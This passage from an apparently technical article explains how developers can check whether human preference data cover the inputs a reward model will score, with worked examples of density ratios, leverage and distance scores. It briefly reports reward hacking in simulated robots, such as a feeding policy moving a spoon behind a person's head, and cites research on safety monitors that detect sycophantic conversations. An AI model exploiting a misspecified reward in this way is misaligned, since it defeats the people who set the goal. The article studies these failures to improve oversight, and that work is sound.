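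The prognostic score, which the statistician Ben Hansen introduced in 2008, makes this precise. It summarizes everything in an input that is relevant to the outcome, so among inputs with the same score, the outcome is unrelated to the other features. D'Amour and colleagues explain that if such a summary exists, overlap is necessary only in the summary, which is often a much weaker requirement. Any set of features that satisfies latent sufficiency is a prognostic score for human verdicts.

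Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *β-Intact-VAE*, observe that a prognostic score can map non-overlapping inputs to overlapping values. In the spelling example, a British and an American response of equal accuracy and length get the same value. The propensity score can't do this because it retains whatever predicts which inputs people judged, and here spelling predicts that perfectly.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, applied a similar idea to text. One of their examples is the effect of an email's politeness on how long it takes to get a reply. Polite and rude emails can't have identical wording, because the wording determines the tone. They therefore trained a language model to predict two reply times for each email, one if it is polite and one if it is rude, and compared emails with similar pairs of predictions. This keeps the information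 that matters for reply time and discards wording that only reveals the tone.

Leaving out features is risky, however, because overlap always looks at least as good without them. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* for a measure they call the overlap divergence. For reward models, this measure is the average of the squared density ratio over the judged data, where the density ratio is how many times more common an input is among the target inputs than in the judged data. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and is infinite if the target contains something that the judged data lack.

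Suppose refusals make up 10% of the judged responses and 30% of the target responses. Against a fixed reference answer, refusals win 20% of comparisons and other responses win 60%. Spelling differs as before and has no effect.

| Features on the list | Overlap divergence | Estimated wins on target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and refusal | Infinite | No estimate |
| Refusal | 1.44 | 48% |
| None | 1.00 | 56% |

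The correct answer is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The empty list has perfect overlap but is wrong by 8 points. Clivio and colleagues show that the error from leaving out a feature is at most the product of how much the omitted information affects the outcome and how much its omission improves the overlap. Here these are the standard deviation of the win rates across judged responses, 0.12, and √(1.44 − 1) = 0.67, so the error is at most 0.08, or 8 points. The result assumes that the divergence is finite before the feature is left out, so it can't justify leaving out spelling. That decision depends on outside knowledge of what people care about, since no annotator has compared the two spellings.

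The benefit also depends on modeling the outcome correctly. In simulations with poor overlap, Clivio and colleagues found that an estimated prognostic score reduced one method's typical error from 1.26 to 0.89 when the outcome model had the right form. When the form was wrong, the error was 4.86 with the prognostic score and 1.62 with a score that predicted the treatment instead.

The extreme case for reward models is using the predicted reward difference as the prognostic score. If the undetermined weight on flattery is 2, the accurate plain response scores 1.4 points below the flattering one. Many judged pairs can have a predicted difference of 1.4 points, so the flattering pair would count as covered. More generally, learning the relevant features from the judged data is circular when those data have the gap that the coverage measure is meant to detect.

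### Features that people ignore and reward models use

Leaving spelling out of the features is safe only if the reward model ignores it too. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show what can happen otherwise in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which uses simulated robots instead of text. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause of the preferences. They computed preferences from a known reward, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, and trained robots to maximize the learned rewards.

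| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon should get close to the person's mouth. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where its distance to the mouth and its signed position along the line of approach change together. The reward model learned to use the signed position, so it gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

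A coverage check that used only distance would miss this problem. A spoon 5 centimeters behind the mouth is at the same distance as one 5 centimeters in front, so both would seem equally well covered. Checking the signed position would show that examples from behind were rare.

In the reaching task, the learned reward favored speed in one joint, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved drastically when the model's input no longer included features irrelevant to the true reward. A coverage check for a reward model should therefore include the features that influence its scores as well as those that influence people. A developer can test whether spelling influences the scores by converting responses from British to American spelling and seeing whether the scores change.

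### Four ways to describe a text

The most direct approach is to name attributes, such as truthfulness, flattery or medical content, and have a person or a language model rate each text. The gaps this approach finds are easy to understand, and developers can count combinations of attributes. But it can't find a gap in an attribute that nobody listed, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider an exhaustive list implausible. Ratings from a language model may also be unreliable on unfamiliar texts, which matter most here.

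Coverage can also be measured in the reward model's own embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text, and a reward model usually computes its score from the last embedding it produces. If a new response's embedding is unlike those of the judged responses, the model extrapolates in the final step of scoring. These embeddings can therefore reveal unfamiliar features that the model uses, even ones that people ignore, but they miss distinctions that the network has discarded. If a flattering and a plain response have the same embedding, the check treats them as equally familiar, even if people strongly prefer one.

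General text embeddings come from models trained for purposes such as search, and typically place texts with similar meanings close together. They don't depend on the preference data, and they work well for finding missing topics or languages. However, they can miss small differences that change the verdict. Two solutions to a math problem that differ only in the final digit may have almost the same embedding, even though only one is right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Less is Enough* that general measures of diversity, based on words, syntax or embeddings, correlated only weakly with how much the training data improved a model.

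Li and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity using a few active features from a much larger set. Many of these features correspond to recognizable ideas, which researchers identify from the passages that activate them. *SparseRM* (2025) examined ten features that helped predict preferences about truthfulness, and four of them concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features for ethical considerations and for structured, analytical content. Such features are especially useful because they may reveal gaps that nobody thought to look for.

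Li and colleagues list the task-relevant features that are active somewhere in a sample of target data but nowhere in the training data, then generate examples that activate them. On reward modeling, this raised accuracy from 62.9% to 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for the best competing data-generation method. A separate test on detecting toxic text is better evidence that coverage itself helped, because performance rose as they covered more of the missing features while the total number of new examples stayed at 200.

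But their measure counts a feature as covered if it is active in at least one training example. It also counts features one at a time, so it can't detect missing combinations. For pairs of responses, it doesn't measure whether a feature differs between the two. Li and colleagues add that features from a single layer of the language model may be insufficient for complex reasoning.

A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its interpretation, which can make the judged data appear to have a gap where it has none. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated new texts resembling those that activate a feature and measured how often the feature was active on them. Most features were active on most of the new texts, but 82 of the 1,347 features with clear interpretations were active on at most half. Human raters examined a sample of the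 texts that did not activate their feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals. So a "flattery" feature might be inactive throughout the judged data even though some responses flatter. In autoencoders with more features, the average feature was active on a smaller share of the new texts, so a larger autoencoder does not necessarily give a more reliable list of gaps.

Because these methods miss different things, it makes sense to combine them. For example, a developer could use sparse-autoencoder features to look for unexpected gaps, then have people rate the suspected attributes directly.

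### Prompts, responses, pairs and judges

Coverage also depends on what the developer counts. The judged data may include every topic in the target prompts, but a newer policy may still answer those prompts in a way no annotator has seen. Counting how often a feature appears in responses is not enough either. If both responses flatter in half of the pairs and neither does in the rest, flattery is common in the data, but the comparisons don't determine its weight in the reward.

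Each feature can be covered while a combination is missing. In the following example, a response's brevity ranges from 0 to 1, and its weight varies with the language and the topic:

| Prompts | Judged pairs | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| English, programming | 400 | 1.0 |
| English, medicine | 300 | −1.0 |
| Spanish, programming | 300 | 0.5 |
| Spanish, medicine | 0 | Undetermined |

There are 300 pairs in Spanish and 300 about medicine, so checking each feature separately finds no gap. If the effects of language and topic add up, the missing weight is −1.0 + (0.5 − 1.0) = −1.5, and only 18% of people would prefer the briefer of two responses that differ only by 1 in brevity. But the judged pairs fit a weight of 0.5 equally well, and with that weight, 62% would prefer it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such interactions are common because, for instance, the best length for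 a summary differs from the best length for creative writing.

Full latent positivity requires coverage of a great many feature combinations. With three yes-or-no features of the prompt and five of each of the two responses, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations. In practice, developers have to decide which interactions are likely to matter and check those.

The people who give the verdicts are part of the combination too. Suppose 600 pairs about medicine have verdicts, all from laypeople, while physicians judged only pairs about cooking. Medicine looks well covered, but there is no evidence about what physicians prefer there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require positivity within each group c whose preferences matter:

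0 < P(zˣ, z, z′ given c) < 1

How serious the gap is depends on whom the reward model is meant to serve. If 80% of laypeople prefer a simple answer and physicians are 5% of users, the share of all users who prefer it must be between 76% and 81%, whatever physicians prefer. If physicians are half of the users, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

The choice of annotators can change the verdict on a prompt, even one with plenty of ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data, which reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators differed from the others in consistency rather than profession.

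Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a missing combination of this kind on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts in the two sets differ noticeably. Another team had added synthetic labels so that every pair had one for each objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt in six training sets of 30,000 examples.

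They compared three reward models. The standard model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computed a shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty if another network could predict the objective from that representation, which was meant to stop the model from relying on the type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set with a verdict on helpfulness:

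| Matching cases in training | Standard | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training example matched, all three models scored 64% to 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. The adversarial model was the best of the three when at least 10% of the training examples were mismatched, but the worst when none were. A better design helped the model learn from about 3,000 mismatched examples, but it did not make up for having none.

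## Comparing the judged data with the inputs the model will score

After choosing the features, a developer checks whether the target inputs contain combinations of them that are rare or missing in the judged data. Counting thousands of combinations one at a time is impractical, so developers often train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier assigns a pair a very high probability of coming from the target inputs, few judged pairs resemble it.

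### The classifier test

The test has five steps:

1. Sample prompts from the intended use and draw two responses to each from the policy that the reward model will score. Put the two responses in random order in both datasets. Otherwise, if the judged data list the preferred response first, the classifier may recognize judged pairs by their order.
2. Pool the judged and target pairs, label each with its source, and split them into, say, five parts. Keep all pairs with the same prompt in the same part.
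3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four and use it to predict p(x), the probability that a pair with features x is a target pair. A flexible classifier can memorize its training data, so its predictions there could separate even two random halves of one dataset.
4. Calibrate the predictions, so that about 90% of the pairs with p = 0.9 really are target pairs.
5. Convert each probability into a density ratio:

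w(x) = (number of judged pairs / number of target pairs) × p(x) / (1 − p(x))

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same formula and computes each ratio only for items that the classifier did not train on. The first factor corrects for the difference in size between the datasets. Suppose there are 10,000 judged pairs and 2,000 target pairs, and each dataset has 100 pairs about chemistry. A chemistry pair is equally likely to come from either dataset, so p = 0.5 and w = 5. This weight is correct because chemistry makes up 5% of the target pairs and 1% of the judged pairs.

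Calibration matters most when p is close to 1. With datasets of equal size, p = 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and p = 0.999 gives 999, so an error of 0.9 percentage points changes the ratio about tenfold. Such predictions are hard to check because 1,000 pairs with p = 0.999 include only one judged pair on average. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that ratios from classifiers are sensitive to calibration and can vary widely when the datasets overlap little.

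Theoretical guarantees for density ratio estimates are limited. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that a nearly optimal classifier gives the density ratio of two distributions that are close to the real ones. But distributions can be close overall and still differ greatly on rare inputs, and the method has to truncate the ratios before using them as weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly. A coverage check can't assume an upper limit, because the ratio is infinite for target inputs outside the support of the judged data.

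### Reading the histogram

Developers can plot the held-out values of p in two histograms, one for judged pairs and one for target pairs. If the datasets are the same size and both histograms are concentrated around 0.5, the classifier found little difference between them. A peak of judged pairs near 0 usually represents surplus data, such as poetry pairs at a company that needs only programming. A peak of target pairs near 1 is more worrying, and developers can read some of those pairs to find out what sets them apart.

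Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, call this kind of inspection an "eyeball test" and say it has no clear error guarantee. The most extreme predictions are especially unreliable. In one of their simulations, 1,000 units had 50 features and every unit had a 50% chance of treatment, so overlap was perfect. Logistic regression still produced some extreme probabilities by chance, which made the overlap look much worse than it was. In another, with 500 units and 1,000 features, a penalized logistic regression made poor overlap look much better than it was.

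A classifier that beats chance does not necessarily indicate a problem. If p always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, no input is more than 1.5 times as common among the target inputs as in the judged data, but a large sample would still show a statistically significant difference.

Near-perfect separation can be harmless. The classifier may be relying on spelling or another feature that affects neither people's verdicts nor the reward model's scores. The developer can then remove that feature and repeat the test. Separation can also occur because a topic makes up a small share of the judged data, even if people have judged many pairs about it. Suppose 99% of 1,000,000 judged pairs are about poetry and 1% are about programming, while all target pairs are about programming. With equal-sized samples of judged and target pairs, the classifier gives programming pairs p = 0.99 and has an AUROC of 99.5%.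 But people have judged 10,000 programming pairs, which may be enough.

Poor separation can also hide a real gap. If 2% of target pairs are in a language that the judged data lack and the rest match the judged data perfectly, the best possible AUROC is 51%. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would probably conclude that the datasets were interchangeable.

### How much information the judged pairs provide

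The density ratio at a judged pair is also the weight that the pair needs when the judged data stand in for the target inputs. For example, a developer can estimate how often the reward model would agree with people on target pairs by taking a weighted average of its agreement on held-out judged pairs. The estimate is imprecise if a few pairs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

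effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If each observation has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². An unweighted average of n observations has variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the value of n that makes these two variances equal.

Suppose 9,900 judged pairs have weight 0.5 and another 100 have weight 50. The weights sum to 4,950 + 5,000 = 9,950, and their squares sum to 2,475 + 250,000 = 252,475. The effective sample size of these 10,000 pairs is therefore 9,950² / 252,475 ≈ 392. For a proportion near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.5. It is larger because only 100 pairs represent about half of the target inputs.

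### Target inputs that have no weight

Only judged pairs have weights, so a kind of input that nobody judged has none. Suppose 30% of the target inputs are about chemistry and 70% are about programming. Nearly all of the 10,000 judged pairs are about programming, and within each topic the judged and target pairs are alike.

| Judged chemistry pairs | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Mean weight |
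|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1,053 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 111 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 0 | None | 10,000 | 0.7 |

The effective sample size falls as chemistry pairs become scarcer, then jumps to its maximum when the last one disappears. In the bottom row, every programming pair has the same weight, 0.7, so the weights look ideal even though nobody has judged 30% of what the reward model will score. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) describes the same pattern in treatment studies, in a chapter based on joint work with Maya Petersen and colleagues. As treated people in a group become rare, their large weights increase the estimate's variance, which serves as a warning. When none are left, the variance can fall while the bias grows rapidly.

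The mean weight does reveal the gap. Let J(x) and T(x) be the shares of the judged data and of the target inputs that have features x. Then, summing over all x in the support,

mean weight = Σ J(x) × T(x)/J(x) = Σ T(x)

J(x) cancels, which leaves the share of target inputs inside the support. A mean well below 1 therefore suggests that some target inputs have no counterpart among the judged pairs. The effective sample size can't detect this because multiplying all the weights by 0.7 leaves it unchanged. Developers should calculate the mean before they rescale the weights to average 1, which would hide the shortfall, and before they cap large weights. In the row with 10 chemistry pairs, a cap of 20 would reduce the mean to 0.72, almost as low as if there were no chemistry pairs.

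A low mean weight does not show whether a rule or chance caused the gap. If the collection procedure selects chemistry once in 100,000 pairs, most samples of 10,000 pairs would contain no chemistry and have a mean weight of 0.7. A sample with one chemistry pair would have a mean of 3.7, because that pair's true weight is 30,000.

Epidemiologists run a similar check on "stabilized" weights, which divide the overall probability of the treatment a person received by its probability given that person's characteristics. These weights should average about 1. According to *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a mean far from 1 may indicate too little variation in treatment or a wrong model. *Causal effect of chemotherapy received dose intensity on survival outcome* used this check to compare several models of how patients came to receive their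 doses. One model gave a mean weight of 0.988 and a largest weight of 5.2, while a more flexible one gave 0.969 and 7.0.

The check is unreliable when the ratio is estimated, because the classifier's errors can hide missing inputs. Suppose noise multiplies half of the estimated weights in the bottom row of the table by 2.45 and divides the other half by 2.45. The mean rises from 0.7 to 1.0, since the overestimates add more than the underestimates subtract. A classifier can also confuse missing inputs with judged ones. Suppose 100 of the judged pairs are about physics, the target inputs contain no physics, and the classifier can't distinguish physics from chemistry. It then gives the physics pairs a weight of 30 instead of their true weight of zero, and the mean is again 1.0.

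A classifier can also cause a false alarm by underestimating p for the rarest judged pairs, which lowers the mean even if no inputs are missing. With datasets of equal size, estimating p as 0.99 instead of 0.999 for a single judged pair out of 10,000 lowers the mean by 0.09. A mean well below 1 is a good reason to look for missing inputs, but a mean near 1 is weak evidence that there are none.

### Simulating the effect of poor overlap

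Petersen, Porter and colleagues recommend a simulation called the parametric bootstrap to show how wrong an estimate is likely to be, which neither the histogram nor the weights show. Yue Wang and colleagues had proposed the method in 2006. An analyst first fits one model of who receives the treatment and another of the outcome, then treats both models as correct and uses them to generate many artificial datasets. Since the true answer is known for these datasets, the analyst can apply the original estimator to each one and compare the average result with the true answer.

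Porter suggests treating the result as a "red flag" if the estimated bias is at least as large as the estimate's standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. The method is deliberately optimistic, because it leaves out most of the error from fitting the wrong models. Porter therefore advises against subtracting the estimated bias from the result.

In one of Porter's simulations, the true effect was 1, samples had 1,000 people, and the probability of treatment ranged from 0.001 to 1. The weighted estimator had a bias of 0.54. The diagnostic's estimate of this bias averaged 0.42 across ten samples and exceeded the standard error in all of them. Keeping the estimated probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the estimator's variance from 0.69 to 0.04 but increased its bias to 1.94, so the estimate was less accurate despite looking more precise. In a harder simulation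 with 200 people, where the treatment nearly coincided with one characteristic, the diagnostic detected only about 35% of the weighted estimator's bias and would have missed the problem in some samples.

A study of drug resistance in HIV shows how useful a warning can be. It covered 401 changes of treatment and tested whether certain mutations made a drug less effective. One mutation was present in only 1% of cases. An estimator that combines weights with an outcome model gave an effect of 2.85 with a standard error of 0.14, which looked conclusive. But the diagnostic estimated a bias of −0.37, more than twice the standard error, so the researchers recalculated the standard error by resampling the data and got 2.77. The study had therefore provided almost no information about that mutation.

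For reward models, the diagnostic's main weakness is that its artificial world contains the same extrapolation as the fitted model. Suppose a company wants to know how often people would prefer its new policy's response to an older policy's. Programming makes up 70% of the inputs and chemistry 30%. People preferred the new response in 60% of the judged programming pairs, and nobody judged any chemistry pairs. If the fitted outcome model predicts 80% for chemistry, the artificial truth is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%. The weighted estimator uses only programming pairs and gives 60%, so the diagnostic gives a bias of −6 points. If the model instead predicts 60% for chemistry, the diagnostic shows no bias, even if people's actual preferences in chemistry differ from that prediction.

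### What a test can establish

The classifier's accuracy can also be used in a formal test that doesn't require a model of the verdicts. D'Amour and colleagues proved that if every unit's probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. An accuracy of 99% therefore rules out any η above 0.01, apart from sampling error.

Lei and colleagues turned this and similar results into the O-value, an upper confidence limit on the largest η for which the condition holds. They split the data, train any classifier on one part, and measure how differently it scores the two groups on the other part. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, as long as the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. A bad classifier scores well-covered and poorly covered inputs similarly, which can only make overlap look better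 than it is.

The basic O-value also penalizes surplus judged data, even though a surplus is harmless for reward models. Lei and colleagues provide a one-sided version that avoids this, and their formulas can be converted into a lower limit on the largest density ratio. Suppose a developer holds out 5,000 judged pairs and 5,000 target pairs, and finds that p is above 0.95 for 30% of the target pairs but only 0.2% of the judged pairs. The observed ratio is 150. The simplest version of the method allows for a sampling error of 2.1 percentage points in each share, so the lower limit is (30 − 2.1) / (0.2 + 2.1) ≈ 12. With 95% confidence, some inputs are at least 12 times as common in the target data as in the judged data. The error allowance covers every threshold, so the developer may choose 0.95 after seeing the results.

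The AUROC gives a similar limit. If its true value is A, the largest density ratio must be at least 1 / (2(1 − A)). An AUROC of 0.99 implies a ratio of at least 50, and 0.995 implies at least 100, which is the ratio for programming pairs in the poetry example. At an AUROC of 0.51, the limit is only 1.02, so it would not reveal the language that made up 2% of the target pairs. In practice, the developer should use a lower confidence limit for A.

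Lei and colleagues tested their method on a well-known study of 185 people in a job training program. Using the one-sided test with a comparison group of 15,992 people from a population survey, they found that poor overlap had reduced efficiency by at least 36% relative to a randomized experiment. With 2,490 people from a second survey, the reduction was at least 59%. They found no loss with the program's own randomized control group.

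A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one does not show that overlap is good. Lei and colleagues explain that the extreme probabilities may occur only in inputs so rare that the sample barely includes them. For instance, if one in 50,000 target inputs is unsupported, a sample of 5,000 will contain none of them 90% of the time. No test can rule out such a gap without assumptions beyond the data.

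In *Testing Limited Overlap*, Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024) propose a test that works in the other direction, so that rejecting the null hypothesis indicates that overlap is limited only mildly or not at all. The test needs only a few of the most extreme propensity scores. Interpreting a rejection this way has to rely partly on assumptions about how probabilities behave at the extremes, and the conclusion applies only to the features in the propensity score.

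## Scoring how far a single input lies from the judged data

The classifier test needs a sample of target inputs, and a developer must repeat it whenever those inputs change. Other scores need only the judged data, so a developer can apply them to each new prompt and pair of responses as it arrives. Of these, leverage suits reward models best. It measures how weakly the judged pairs determine a reward difference.

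### Leverage of a reward difference

Many reward models end in a linear head. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, and the head multiplies it by a list of weights w to give the reward, r = w·z. The reward difference between two responses is w·d, where d = z − z′ is the difference between their embeddings. Training picks the weights that minimize the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

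To see how firmly the data hold w·d in place, we can look at how sharply this total curves around its minimum. Its matrix of second derivatives is

C = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the judged pairs, pᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i, and I is the identity matrix. The outer product dᵢdᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries of dᵢ. A feature that never differs within a judged pair adds nothing to the sum, which leaves only λ. The inverse of C approximates the covariance matrix of the weights, so dᵀC⁻¹d approximates the variance of w·d.

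The Bayesian linear layer in *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because they change whenever the weights do. Without them, each new judged pair simply adds one term:

H = Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

leverage(d) = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each of the 1,000 judged pairs in the flattery example contrasts accuracy 1 with accuracy 0 and length 1 with length 0. The accurate response is the longer one in half of the pairs, and no response flatters. Every feature difference is then (±1, ±1, 0). The squares add up to 1,000 for accuracy, 1,000 for length and 0 for flattery, and the products of accuracy and length cancel. With λ = 1, H has 1,001, 1,001 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

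leverage(d) = √(d₁²/1,001 + d₂²/1,001 + d₃²)

The table uses the earlier weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for length, and assumes that the base model left the weight on flattery at 2.

| First response minus second | Predicted share preferring the first | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy +1 | 95% | 0.03 |
| Accuracy +0.2, length −0.6 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Flattery +1 | 88% | 1.00 |
| Accuracy +0.4, flattery −0.6 | 50% | 0.60 |

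Two of these pairs have a predicted share of 50%, for different reasons. In the pair that differs in accuracy and length, the judged data determine both weights precisely, and the two effects cancel. In the pair that differs in accuracy and flattery, the even split depends on a weight that no verdict has influenced. If that weight were −2, this pair's predicted share would be 92%, while the other's would stay at 50%. Leverage separates the two cases because it depends only on which pairs people judged, not on their verdicts. A kind of pair on which people split evenly therefore scores as low as one on which they agree.

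Leverage also responds correctly to new labels. Another 1,000 pairs of the same design would lower the score for a one-unit difference in accuracy from 0.032 to 0.022 but leave the score for a one-unit difference in flattery at 1. Ten pairs that differ by one unit of flattery and nothing else would lower the flattery score to 0.30.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result that connects leverage to actual errors. If the true reward is linear in known features and its weights have a limited size, their result implies that, with high probability,

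error in the reward difference ≤ K × leverage

where K is the same for every pair. It depends on the numbers of features and judged pairs, on λ and on the assumed limit on the weights. For flattery, this bound can be no tighter than a multiple of that assumed limit.

Flattery scores 1/√λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.01, 1 when λ = 1 and 0.1 when λ = 100, while accuracy scores about 0.03 in all three cases. A large λ can therefore make an unsupported pair look almost covered. Including the omitted factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with λ = 1 would raise accuracy's score from 0.03 to 0.18, because lopsided comparisons give less information about the exact weights, but flattery would still score 1.

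The calculation is cheap. For an embedding with 4,096 entries, H has about 17 million entries, and the developer inverts it once. But leverage can miss several kinds of gap:

- **Missing combinations.** In the earlier example with no Spanish pairs about medicine, suppose the judged pairs all differ by 1 in brevity, and the features let the weight on brevity shift with language and with topic. A Spanish medical pair that differs by 1 in brevity then scores only 0.10, because the formula assumes that the two shifts add up. With a separate feature for the combination, it scores 1.0.
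- **Small steps in an unsupported direction.** Leverage is proportional to the size of d, so a difference of 0.03 in flattery scores as low as a difference of 1 in accuracy. Dividing by the length of d shows whether people have judged differences in that direction at all.
- **Distinctions that the embedding lacks.** These are missing from d as well.

### Why the score needs a difference

*RewardUQ* builds H from feature differences but scores each response separately, as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and adds the two uncertainties when it compares responses. This sum is never smaller than the leverage of the difference and can be far larger. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses to one prompt, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). If people have compared these two responses 1,000 times, the feature difference, (0, 1), has a leverage of 0.03 with λ = 1. Scored separately, each response gets about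 1, because the feature they share cancels in every comparison. The sum is 2, so a well-covered comparison looks uncovered.

Building H from single responses also causes a more dangerous error. In the earlier case, both responses flatter in half of the 1,000 judged pairs and neither does in the rest. The sum of zzᵀ over all 2,000 responses then has a large entry for flattery, so a one-unit difference in flattery scores 0.04, although the correct score is still 1.

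Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, make the same distinction in their theory. They measure coverage of the rewards with the covariance of feature differences, and use the covariance of single features only to measure coverage of how actions change the environment.

Reinforcement learning often scores one response at a time, so there is no natural second response to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed reference vector from the response's features and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. For a language model, a response to the same prompt from the original policy is a reasonable reference, because subtracting its features also cancels the features of the prompt.

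### Distances from judged texts

Other scores measure how unusual an input is, without assuming a linear reward. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives a general reason to do this. It proves that if two models with limited slopes agree near the center of the data, the maximum possible disagreement between them at another point grows in proportion to that point's distance from the center. A good fit to the judged data is therefore weaker evidence about which model to trust on inputs further away.

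The Mahalanobis distance compares an embedding with the average judged embedding, and counts a deviation as large if the judged embeddings vary little in that direction. If μ is their mean and S their covariance matrix,

M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ))

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use this distance alongside guard models, which are classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. They fit μ and S to the activations in the guard model's last hidden layer for safe training conversations, then measure the distance of each new conversation. This requires one pass through the reference data and a matrix the size of H.

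Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar a text is, so it can miss a familiar text whose reward the comparisons don't determine. In the example where either both responses flatter or neither does, every judged response has a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, so the distance would not flag a comparison between a flattering response and a plain one. The distance can also miss unfamiliar texts if the network represents them like familiar ones. Feng and colleagues found that the activations for ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic conversations also lay along this line, although the training data contained none, and adding the distance helped less on them than on conversations far from the line.

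The reference data determine what the distance means. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calculates squared Mahalanobis distances in a reward model's internal representation and flags responses with a p-value below a cutoff such as 0.01. Its reference data are responses the policy generated before reinforcement learning. The score therefore measures how far a response is from the policy's earlier responses. This matches distance from the judged data only if people judged responses similar to those earlier ones.

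Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the detector is meant to find. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili and found that a guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced this to 7.6%. The flags were false alarms for a safety monitor, but they would be correct for a reward model whose annotators read only English. Adding 20 Swahili texts to that model's reference data without having anyone compare them would suppress the flags but leave the model without human feedback on Swahili.

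Nearest-neighbor distance uses individual judged inputs instead of their average. A developer stores the features of every judged input, measures the distance from a new input to each, and reports the distance to the closest or, say, the tenth closest. With 100,000 judged inputs and 4,096 features, this takes about 410 million subtractions per new input, although approximate search can reduce the cost. King and Zeng use a distance due to the statistician John Gower:

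G(x, xᵢ) = average over features of |difference in the feature| / (range of the feature)

A value of 0.3 means that the two points are, on average, 30% of the way across the data from each other. King and Zeng then report the share of the data within a chosen radius. In a dataset on forms of government, about 25% of the observations were within 0.1 of a hypothetical case in which Hungary became a full democracy in 1989. Almost none were that close to a hypothetical case in which Saudi Arabia became a full democracy in 1996.

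Averaging distance over features can hide a difference in the one that matters. If the judged pairs have differences of (±1, ±1, 0) in accuracy, length and flattery, and each feature has a range of 2, then a covered pair with differences of (0.2, −0.6, 0) is 0.20 from its closest judged pair. An uncovered pair with differences of (1, 1, 1) is only 0.17 from its closest judged pair, because the two match on accuracy and length. Nearest-neighbor distance therefore ranks the uncovered pair as more familiar.

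The convex-hull test gives a yes-or-no answer. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. A new point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of the judged points:

x = Σ γᵢxᵢ, with every γᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ γᵢ = 1

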